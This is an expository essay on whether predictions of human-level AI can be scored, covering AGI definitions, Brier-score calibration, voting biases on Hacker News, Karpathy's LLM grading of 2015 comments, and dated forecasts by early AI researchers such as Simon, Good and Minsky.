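# Are online debates about AI timelines informative? The record of expert and lay predictions of human-level AI

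## What a timeline prediction claims and how it can be scored

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, expressed as a date or as probabilities over dates. Most of the debate is about human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have published predicted dates for it since the 1950s, and survey teams, forecasting tournaments and prediction websites now collect such dates in large numbers. The public also argues about it, often on Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its mostly technical readers comment under usernames, and votes determine the order of the comments.

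In an invented but typical exchange under a story about a new model, one commenter writes that we will have AGI by 2030, and another replies that it is decades away. Unless something very dramatic had happened, someone who reread the thread in January 2031 to see who was right couldn't tell. The commenters didn't say what would count as AGI, or agree on who would judge the outcome and on what evidence. They also gave no probabilities, so "by 2030" could have meant near-certainty or a hunch at 55%. "Decades away" was the safer prediction because it has no deadline after which it counts as wrong.

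*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be correct.

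### What counts as human-level AI

The companies building these systems describe AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares this with descriptions from Google (at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks) and Microsoft (matching human performance at all tasks), and points out that none of them specifies which human to use as the standard. It could be the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, or an average over everyone.

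Survey researchers have defined their terms more carefully. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as jury service. The HLMI wording comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead bases its definition on the psychology of human cognition and excludes physical tasks.

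Forecasting sites need something a stranger can check. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required one unified system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's) at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- 90% on a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas;
- a 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages;
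- all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play.

If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it.

| Term | Source | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI | Highly autonomous systems beat humans at most economically valuable work |
| AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | One system has the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult |
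| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | For every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply |
| Transformative AI | Sarma and colleagues | AI changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus | One unified system passes the four tests above |

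A system with no body could satisfy the second row and fail the fourth, which covers surgeons and truck drivers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that this spread is more than noise around a single underlying quantity, and survey answers do shift by decades depending on the wording. But Sarma and colleagues find that even when the definition is held fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions.

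The drawback of checkable rules is that they narrow the target, which usually makes it easier to hit. Sarma and colleagues therefore suspect that prediction-market dates are earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions. Metaculus retitled its question and now calls the target "weakly general" AI. It also has a second, harder question, which Manifold, a rival prediction market, copies in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The harder question uses a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. Its tests need only be ones that at least some humans can complete, whereas the older question's tests were all supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

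### A date, a median date and a distribution

The simplest prediction is a single date, such as AGI in 2030. Taken literally, it is almost certain to be false, since arrival in 2029 or 2031 would make it wrong. People usually mean the date as a best guess. A reader can then measure how many years off it was, but can't tell how surprised the forecaster should be by the error.

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. A forecast of "50% by 2040" is not refuted if 2041 begins without human-level AI, because the forecaster also gave a 50% chance to it arriving later or never. Arrival in 2035 would not vindicate the forecast either.

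If human-level AI has not arrived by 2040, that still gives some information about a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance, provided there is another forecast to compare. If a second forecaster had said 10%, non-arrival was 90% likely on her view and 50% likely on his. It therefore shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.8 in her favour, which is only weak evidence. If a third forecaster had said 95%, non-arrival was only 5% likely on that view, so it favours the 50% forecaster over the third by ten to one.

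A full distribution, which gives a probability for every date, is much more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2041, and she has learned nothing else, she should remove the 50% she had assigned to dates that have passed and double the rest. Her chance of arrival by 2060 becomes 40/50, or 80%, and her median moves to about 2052 (if the curve is a straight line between 2040 and 2060). An honest forecaster's median should therefore move later as years pass without an arrival, and this does not by itself show that she was wrong.

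Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the retitled question with the four tests, provides a full probability distribution. At the end of August 2025, its 1,674 forecasters put 25% on arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030, with 2.3% on dates after 2200. The distribution is lopsided, with fifteen months between the first two dates and more than three years between the next two. Quoting this forecast as "Metaculus says 2027" omits most of that information. It would not have been surprising for January 2026 to pass without such a system, because the forecasters had put a 75% chance on a later date.

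Few people can draw such a curve unaided, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on it. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half were given three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. That year, the headline date in such a survey, may differ from the median of the respondents' individual 50% dates, and it depends slightly on the choice of a gamma distribution.

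### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the things she gives 70%, about 70% happen. The usual way to put a number on a set of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scoring systems tempted weather forecasters to hedge, or to play the system, and so to announce something other than what they believed. He wanted a score that would not do this. In its modern form, for $N$ yes-or-no questions with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), it is

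$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. (This has an awkward consequence for median dates: "50% by 2040", scored as a yes-or-no question, earns 0.25 if the AI arrives and 0.25 if it doesn't. To learn anything from the score, one needs other points on the curve.)

Why squares? If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and announces $q$, her expected score is

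$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when she announces what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21; if she announces 100% instead, it is 0.30. Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that scoring by the gap without squaring it would reward extreme answers. Under that rule, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for announcing 70% and only 0.30 for announcing 100%.

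Here are five invented forecasts, with the sums done by hand. The last column belongs to a rival who said 40% to everything.

| Question, all due within a year | Stated chance | Happened? | Squared gap | Rival's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases a new flagship model | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| A model passes a chosen exam | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| A driverless taxi service opens in a chosen city | 70% | no | 0.49 | 0.16 |
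| A robot folds laundry as fast as a shop worker | 30% | no | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| An AI-written novel wins a chosen prize | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.128** | **0.240** |

More than three quarters of the first forecaster's score comes from the taxi question. If the service had opened, her score would have been 0.048 instead of 0.128. With only five questions, one event can make a decent forecaster look brilliant or terrible. A third person who gave 100% to the first three questions and 0% to the other two would have called four out of five correctly, but would score 0.2, worse than the first forecaster, because they were fully confident in the one they got wrong.

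The rival is perfectly calibrated because he said 40% each time and two of the five things happened. But he only quoted the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes", which gives no information about which two would happen. Brier described this problem in 1950. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 that saying 30% every day would have scored. (His scale runs from 0 to 2, so the modern equivalents are half these scores.) He warned that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. To be useful, a forecaster must also give probabilities near 0% or 100% fairly often, and be right when doing so.

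Kolassa separates calibration from resolution by splitting the Brier score into three parts. The score equals reliability (the penalty for miscalibration), minus resolution (the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones), plus uncertainty (the difficulty of the questions, regardless of who answers them). In his example of 64 forecasts, these are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, for a total of 0.199 after rounding. A forecaster who always quoted the base rate would get zero for the first two and a total of 0.249. Similarly, a commenter who answers every "by next year" claim with "5%" may be calibrated for a decade without helping readers tell which claims to take seriously.

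### Why long-range calibration is out of reach for now

Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and human-level AI would arrive only once. Splitting the question into yearly forecasts doesn't help much. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of arrival each year, another gives 5%, and nothing happens for twenty years, the 1% forecaster has the better Brier score every year (0.0001 against 0.0025, where lower is better). If human-level AI then arrives in year 21, their averages over the whole period are 0.047 and 0.045, which puts the 5% forecaster slightly ahead. A reader who compared their scores at any earlier point would have favored the 1% forecaster. Even after arrival, every forecaster would have been scored on the same single event.

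A key finding of Sarma and colleagues is that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They add that skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. There is also no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitics). RAND discloses that large language models did the primary drafting of this review, with human researchers directing, reviewing and fact-checking, so its details are worth checking. At one point it describes HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the wording of Grace and colleagues, which covers every task. Readers can confirm the calibration finding without trusting the drafting, because forecasts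 of an event cannot resolve "yes" before people agree that the event has happened.

That leaves three partial tests: predictions whose dates have passed, near-term milestones, and the way forecasters revise.

Predictions whose dates have passed are the most direct evidence, but they are a skewed sample. As long as human-level AI has not arrived, every predicted arrival date that has passed is wrong, and predictions of later dates can't yet be scored. The sample would include someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1990, but not a colleague who predicted 2060. The failed predictions therefore show that some people were too hasty, but they don't measure the accuracy of everyone who made a prediction.

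Predictions about narrow milestones provide more outcomes to score. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about tasks such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee and matching the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the ten-year predictions can be scored in 2026. Scoring them is harder because "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, so a task may count as feasible even if nobody has tried it. A larger problem is that people who predict these milestones well may not predict human-level AI well.

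A forecaster's revisions can be checked before human-level AI arrives. If she expects to raise her probability for 2040 next year, she should raise it now, because her future probability for a fixed date should, on average, equal today's. Take the invented forecaster who gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, her probability for 2040 should drop to 40/90, or about 44%. If it has arrived, her probability should be 100%. Weighted by the chances she gave each outcome, these average to 50% (0.9 × 44.4% + 0.1 × 100%). So when a forecaster's probability for the same date and definition moves in the same direction year after year, that suggests she was slow to take in evidence she could have used earlier, though it can also be luck or a series of real surprises. Someone who knows nothing about AI can pass this test by changing her probability only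 to account for the years that have passed.

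## What Hacker News threads contain, and how their predictions held up

Hacker News comments can rarely be scored as predictions. In a December 2025 discussion of this problem, one user reckoned that only a tiny fraction of them are falsifiable predictions. Readers usually come away with an impression that the thread was sceptical or excited. That impression depends a good deal on who commented, who voted and how early they did so.

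### How a thread gets its visible opinion

Hacker News shows 30 stories to a page, and a new story enters the main ranking once its score passes a small threshold. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) compares stories that entered with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. These stories were about equally popular when they entered, so their starting positions depended mostly on the scores and ages of the other stories. Starting position still had a large effect on final score. Few users look at the second page, so stories that started there had little chance of a high score.

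Most people who open a thread write nothing. An old rule of thumb about online communities is that 1% of users create material, 9% contribute a little and 90% only read. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) suggests that voting on Reddit, a larger site that works similarly, may be even more lopsided.

Suppose that 10,000 people read a story about AGI, and half of them expect it within ten years. If 1% of that half and 3% of the doubters post one comment each, the thread will have 50 comments from people who expect AGI within ten years and 150 from doubters. It will look three-to-one sceptical even though its readers are evenly split. Nobody can correct for this from the thread alone, because it doesn't show how many people on each side stayed silent.

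Votes then decide which comments most people see. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) reports that Reddit users were about four times more likely to interact with the top post than with the tenth. If the same held for comments, and 2% of the people who read a comment upvoted it, a top comment with 1,000 readers would collect 20 votes while an equally good one in tenth place would collect 5. The extra votes would help keep the top comment in place. This favours people who comment early, before there is much competition.

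Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how a single early vote affects later voting on a social news site. They randomly upvoted some of about 100,000 new comments, downvoted others and left the rest alone, so differences in quality couldn't explain the results. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and upvoted comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no clear effect on final scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users added downvotes while others upvoted to correct the fake vote, and the two responses cancelled out. He also says that the fake votes led more people to vote, but at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

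This may not carry over to Hacker News. Muchnik and his co-authors found the effect for politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect it for information technology. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that the site they studied sorted comments by recency, so an extra vote changed the number that people saw but not the comment's place on the page. Hacker News instead hides a comment's score from everyone except its author and uses votes to help set the order.

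Reddit is the closer comparison, since votes there affect position. In the *Random Voting Effects* experiment, one random upvote raised a post's average final score, and one random downvote lowered it. *Rating Effects* attributes the gain from upvotes largely to the extra visibility. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) separated the effects of position and visible votes by varying the order of stories and whether people could see earlier votes. Visible votes affected popularity about half as much as position did, so hiding the scores probably removes the smaller distortion but leaves the effect of position.

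The author's name may also influence votes. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) lists reputation as a separate bias, alongside position and earlier votes, on sites that show a reputation score next to each answer. Hacker News doesn't show these scores next to comments, but regulars recognise each other.

Hacker News does not reward commenters for giving a date or a probability. Readers vote within hours, but the outcome won't be known for years, if ever. Someone who writes "35% by 2032" invites an argument about definitions and gets nothing in 2032 for being right. It is easier to write, as one user did in 2025, that AGI would take "anything from a few years to a few decades", which would fit arrival in either 2028 or 2055.

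### Karpathy's experiment

The closest thing to a systematic check of old Hacker News predictions is a small project by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, which he describes in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He had been reading the site's front page from exactly ten years earlier and mentally grading the comments for foresight when he realised that a language model might do this better. He built the software in about three hours, with another model writing the code.

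The program collected the 30 front-page stories from each day of December 2015. For each story, it sent the article and the full comment thread to GPT-5.1 Thinking, a new OpenAI model at the time. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a thread. According to the project's website, *HN Time Capsule*, the model also had a browser tool.

Karpathy's prompt had six parts:

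1. a short summary of the article and the discussion;
2. what ended up happening to the topic;
3. awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments;
4. anything else notable;
5. letter grades for individual users, with an optional reason for each;
6. a score from 0 to 10 for how interesting the thread was in retrospect.

He then collected each user's letter grades across the month and ranked users by an average of the kind that the film site IMDb uses, which pulls people with few grades towards the overall mean. In the resulting *Hall of Fame*, the top user has 25 grades and a score of 3.83, and the runner-up has 41 grades and a score of 3.73. The adjustment for small numbers is mild. Sixth place rests on three grades, two of which are for comments about the messaging app Telegram on the same day. (If an A+ counts as 4.3, those three grades average 4.2, and the adjustment brings them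 down to 3.63.)

Karpathy presented this as a fun exercise and reported that he had browsed the results for a few hours and found them very interesting. He hoped it would also show that people can train themselves to predict better. The user __rito__ posted the essay to Hacker News, where it drew 636 points and 261 comments. One reader pointed out that the essay did not evaluate whether the grades were any good.

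### What the grades rewarded

The top user, pcwalton, was a Mozilla engineer who worked on the programming language Rust and on Servo, an experimental browser engine. All 25 of his grades concern programming languages, browsers or software libraries. On a generous count, the reasons given for about seven of them describe a claim about the future, such as that JavaScript would remain the main language for web pages. The first A+ on his list is for emphasising that browsers should isolate their parts from each other for security. A reader in the thread on Karpathy's essay looked up the comment, which was a useful announcement that Servo had just started doing this, not a forecast.

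Users further down the list also got grades for comments that contained little or no prediction. The fourth-placed user got an A for an accurate account of how the American general Curtis LeMay stripped the gun turrets from his bombers in the Second World War. The runner-up got a B for a comment that GPT-5.1 itself described as "more summary than prediction", and another B for one with "no strong prediction". A user in fourteenth place got a C, and the stated reason was that he had made no visible prediction. GPT-5.1 didn't treat people who hadn't predicted anything consistently, although the prompt didn't require it to grade everyone.

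Some of the bad grades look less justified than the good ones. One user got a C- for saying that the programming language Swift "could become a serious Javascript competitor", though the comment reads more like an enthusiast's hope than a forecast. Another got an F for doubting that every website needed encryption, even though he had partly changed his mind and updated the same comment to thank people for pointing out things he hadn't considered. A third got an F for mentioning two free security-certificate providers that browsers later stopped trusting. The seventh-placed user recommended the same two providers but got an A, "docked slightly", because the rest of his analysis was good.

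Karpathy agreed in the discussion that the model too readily graded comments for being good or bad in general. He had also noticed that it recognised many usernames and seemed a little biased by who the people were. The prompt included the names, and its sample answer paired particular usernames with an A+ or an F. One reader suggested repeating the exercise with the names shuffled, which would show how much of a well-known user's grade came from the name. The whole month cost $58, so this test would be cheap.

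A more basic problem is that GPT-5.1 decided what each person had predicted after it had worked out what happened. A grader who knows the outcome can read a vague comment from 2015, such as one saying a technology had "real potential", as foresight if the technology succeeded or as hype if it failed. To avoid this, one person or model could extract the predictions without seeing usernames or later events, and another could mark each as true, false or impossible to judge. Another reader proposed roughly this method. It would probably produce far fewer grades, because most of the comments would drop out at the first step.

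Even if the grades are correct, the ranking has no baseline to compare them against. Predicting that things would stay the same was often right over these ten years, and it takes little insight. One user with a high score credited it mostly to such predictions, including that visual programming languages would go nowhere and that a certain type of chip would stay niche. This is the same problem as with the rain forecaster who always quotes the base rate. Giving credit for foresight requires knowing how likely the outcome looked in 2015, either from probabilities in the comments or from betting prices at the time. An A+ should count for much less if 95% of readers already believed the prediction than if only 5% did.

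Luck matters too, because the list shows the best of a large group. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled users have four grades each, and every grade has a 40% chance of being an A or better. About 26 of them would still get four out of four (0.4⁴ is 2.56%) and fill the top of the ranking. Karpathy put his intermediate data online, so anyone could check whether the users who did well in the first half of December also did well in the second half. If they did, that would only show that the grades measure something stable about a user, which could be expertise, a confident style or a famous name.

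The experiment provides almost no evidence about AI timelines. The top sixteen places in the *Hall of Fame* are based on 150 grades, of which two concern machine learning and one concerns driverless taxis. One of the machine-learning grades is an A for predicting that people would use machine learning to search for better model designs. The other is a B for saying that a certain kind of automatically built system was not yet as powerful as humans in 2015, which GPT-5.1 judged to have been correct at the time. Neither grade's explanation includes a date for human-level AI. A high place on this list shows, at most, that someone knew a lot about the subjects he commented on that month, such as Rust or encryption.

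### The thread on OpenAI's founding

The top story on Hacker News on 11 December 2015 was the announcement of OpenAI, which became the best-known AI company of the next decade. The *HN Time Capsule* page for that day lists the story with 1,107 points and 376 comments, and GPT-5.1 rated it 10 out of 10 for interest. Two of the other 29 stories on the page were about AI, one of them also about OpenAI. The three AI stories drew 614 comments, about 19% of the page's total. AI probably had a smaller share on most other days that month.

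OpenAI's founding announcement gave commenters no date to dispute, although its thread is the likeliest of the old ones to contain timeline predictions. OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Most of the announcement described how the organisation would work as a non-profit, free from the need to make money for investors, and how it would try to spread the benefits of AI widely. One commenter later described his comment there as exploring whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing. That is a reasonable question to debate, but no later event could settle it on its own.

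The table sorts some statements from around the announcement, and two from other Hacker News threads, into timeline claims, arguments and remarks. It also has a row for commitments because the announcement included an important one.

| Statement | Kind | Can anyone judge it now? |
|---|---|---|
| There won't be any more AI winters (a Hacker News comment from 2015; an AI winter is a collapse in funding and interest) | Timeline claim | It has held so far, but with no end date it can never come true |
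| AGI will take from a few years to a few decades (a Hacker News comment from 2025) | Timeline claim | No, and it will be hard to call wrong for decades |
| OpenAI will be a non-profit with no need to generate a financial return (the announcement) | Commitment | Yes; OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019 |
| Freedom from financial obligations lets researchers focus on doing good (the announcement) | Argument | Hardly, because OpenAI did not stay free of them |
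| Would "AI for everyone" be good? (a comment in the thread) | Argument | Only in part, since it depends on values |
| "I was so sure" there would be a deal to fund an older AI safety group instead (a reaction on another forum) | Remark | It was wrong, but the writer only mentioned the prediction after it had failed |

The user who had commented on AI winters brought the comment up again in December 2025 and jokingly asked where to collect his prize. Another user replied that it was too soon to judge, and that the AI companies were still spending far more than they earned. A third said the claim wasn't testable because it extends indefinitely into the future. All three have a point. Someone who had put an 80% probability in 2015 on there being no AI winter before 2025 would have a good result on record by now.

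GPT-5.1 got a detail wrong even on the statement that is easiest to judge, the one about OpenAI's structure. It wrote that the original promise "now reads almost like an alternate timeline" and that OpenAI is today a capped-profit entity, meaning a company that limits what investors can earn. OpenAI had replaced that arrangement with a public benefit corporation in October 2025, about six weeks before Karpathy ran the experiment. The overall verdict still holds, although the change was a matter of public record and OpenAI is the company that made GPT-5.1.

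Old announcements can also change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) includes a copy of the announcement posted that day, which says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's site now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A 2015 comment about the word "safely" would seem confused to anyone who checked it against the current page. A smaller problem is that when moderators give a story a second chance on the front page, Hacker News resets the displayed times of its existing comments, so a comment can appear more recent than it is. An archived copy is therefore more reliable for checking whether a prediction came before an event.

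The main question behind the 2015 thread, whether OpenAI would build AGI, was still unsettled ten years later. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "it now looks like we have a shot to succeed at our mission". A commenter who had predicted in 2015 that OpenAI would build AGI and one who had predicted it never would could both have read that as support for their view.

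### What a reader can take from a thread

Threads attract knowledgeable people. The sixth-placed user in Karpathy's ranking, moxie, created the encrypted messaging app Signal, and his A+ grades were for explaining how Telegram stored people's messages. A reader who followed up that comment in 2015 would have learned something true and important about Telegram, whatever the comment's score. Similarly, if someone who trains models says in a thread on AI timelines that a benchmark is flawed, and links to the evidence, readers who find the comment can check the evidence themselves, wherever the comment appears on the page.

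Threads also show which views exist and what people who hold them consider their best arguments, but for the reasons above they don't show how common those views are. A sceptical comment at the top of an AGI thread shows that some people are sceptical and that other people liked how one of them put it. It can't be converted into a probability of AGI by 2035. The ratio of optimistic to pessimistic comments isn't a usable forecast either, because it mixes up how likely people think AGI is, how strongly they feel about it and how many of them were online at the time.

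Studies of scored forecasts give some evidence that the wording of a comment could show whether its author is worth listening to. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) examined the explanations that people wrote alongside forecasts on a geopolitical forecasting site, and financial analysts' reports predicting company earnings. It measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion, and found that a model using only the language could predict who was more skilled. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2022) found that the best forecasters made more use of comparison classes (asking how often similar things had happened before) and weighed conflicting considerations more.

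Those features are reasonable to look for in a comment, but only as a weak signal. Everyone in these studies had answered questions with definite outcomes, usually fairly soon, so the researchers could compare the writing with a score for accuracy. No such score exists yet for AI timelines. Hacker News comments also compete for votes, which forecasting rationales mostly don't, so a confident tone may reflect what gets upvoted more than what the commenter believes. People can also learn to write "the base rate is low, but on the other hand" without having looked up a base rate. And commenters can leave a thread at any point, whereas forecasters in a structured debate have to give a number and then say whether the other side's arguments changed it.

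Several users who looked through Karpathy's results concluded that the "boring" predictions had held up best and the exciting ones had aged badly. Others objected that predicting tomorrow's sunrise is also boring and correct. Users also disagreed about which prediction about AI was the boring one. One argued that language models had improved enormously for three years, so the boring prediction was that they would keep improving and go well past human ability. Others replied that every technology levels off eventually, so the boring prediction was a plateau. Each side could point to a trend that had held in the past, but nobody gave a year by which the plateau should be visible, or a level of ability that would rule it out. One commenter made a more specific claim, that no system based on a language model would beat the best human hackers when simply told to break into a newspaper's website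 and steal its users' passwords. Unlike most comments, this names a task and a standard of comparison, but it has no deadline or agreed judge.

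## Dated predictions since the 1950s, and whether they cluster

Several well-known AI researchers put dates on their predictions, which Hacker News commenters rarely do. Most of those dates have passed, and people who distrust AI forecasts often quote the predictions that failed. The quotations are usually one line long, so it is hard to tell what the person was predicting or how many colleagues agreed.

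### The early optimists

Alan Turing made one of the most precise early predictions in 1950. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. The prediction was specific enough to check, and no computer had met it by 2000.

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, did more to give the field its reputation for overconfidence. The paper is the text of a speech that Herbert Simon gave at a banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957. He and Allen Newell had worked on a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and he told the audience that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his four predictions for the next ten years:

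1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after forty years instead of ten.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though people could argue about its importance.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Nobody can settle this one, because Simon didn't say which critics, or how many. He mentioned that a computer in Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge liked the results.
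4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs. This had not happened by 1967.

The blog's version of the fourth prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any psychological theory and make the prediction trivially true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full sentence in a book chapter on Simon. They also report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech, so Simon was not just repeating what everyone believed.

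None of the four is a prediction of human-level AI. For that, people usually quote Simon's claim that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". They often date it to his 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980, not 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

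Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) finds that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay about the companies of 1985 hold up remarkably well. In that essay, Simon thought people were most useful as flexible problem-solvers who could see, handle things and walk to wherever the problem was.

This context excuses Simon's prediction less than it seems to. Comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth giving to people, and people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Simon's forecast for employment was modest, but he also said that machines would be technologically capable of any work, and in 1980 they were nowhere near that. His claim was still weaker than a prediction of HLMI, which also requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

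I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, changed his predicted date for advanced machine intelligence several times between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems in science. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. By 1970 he had settled on about 1994, give or take ten years. All four dates have passed, but the 1965 prediction is the least wrong because "more probable than not" could mean a probability of only 55%.

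Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted more definitely that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is perhaps 25 to 30 years, so this prediction had failed by the late 1990s.

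### The quotation Minsky denied

A more extreme prediction is attributed to Minsky in a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. People still cite this as the classic failed AI forecast.

Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". A researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach wrote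 that it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

These errors show that Darrach was careless, but they don't prove that he invented the quotation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and asked him not to use such a remark unless Minsky said it three times. So Minsky could have said something like the quotation without meaning it. Either way, it is poor evidence of what he believed and is better left out of a list of failed predictions.

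People who quote Darrach's article tend to leave out that he checked the timetable with other AI researchers. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which was still far too optimistic.

Minsky later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. McCarthy was already saying in April 1972 that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made.

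### Sceptics, and a survey from 1972

Other scientists doubted the optimists from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to expect more from computers. Minsky was willing to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce, unconvinced, asked how long he would have to wait for Minsky to win such bets. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, but like most sceptics he gave no date.

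Some of the pessimists were wrong too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have, but machine translation is now routine. The best-known case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in a 1965 report for RAND that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to an MIT program called Mac Hack. Dreyfus objected that he had described the programs of the time, not the limits of later ones.

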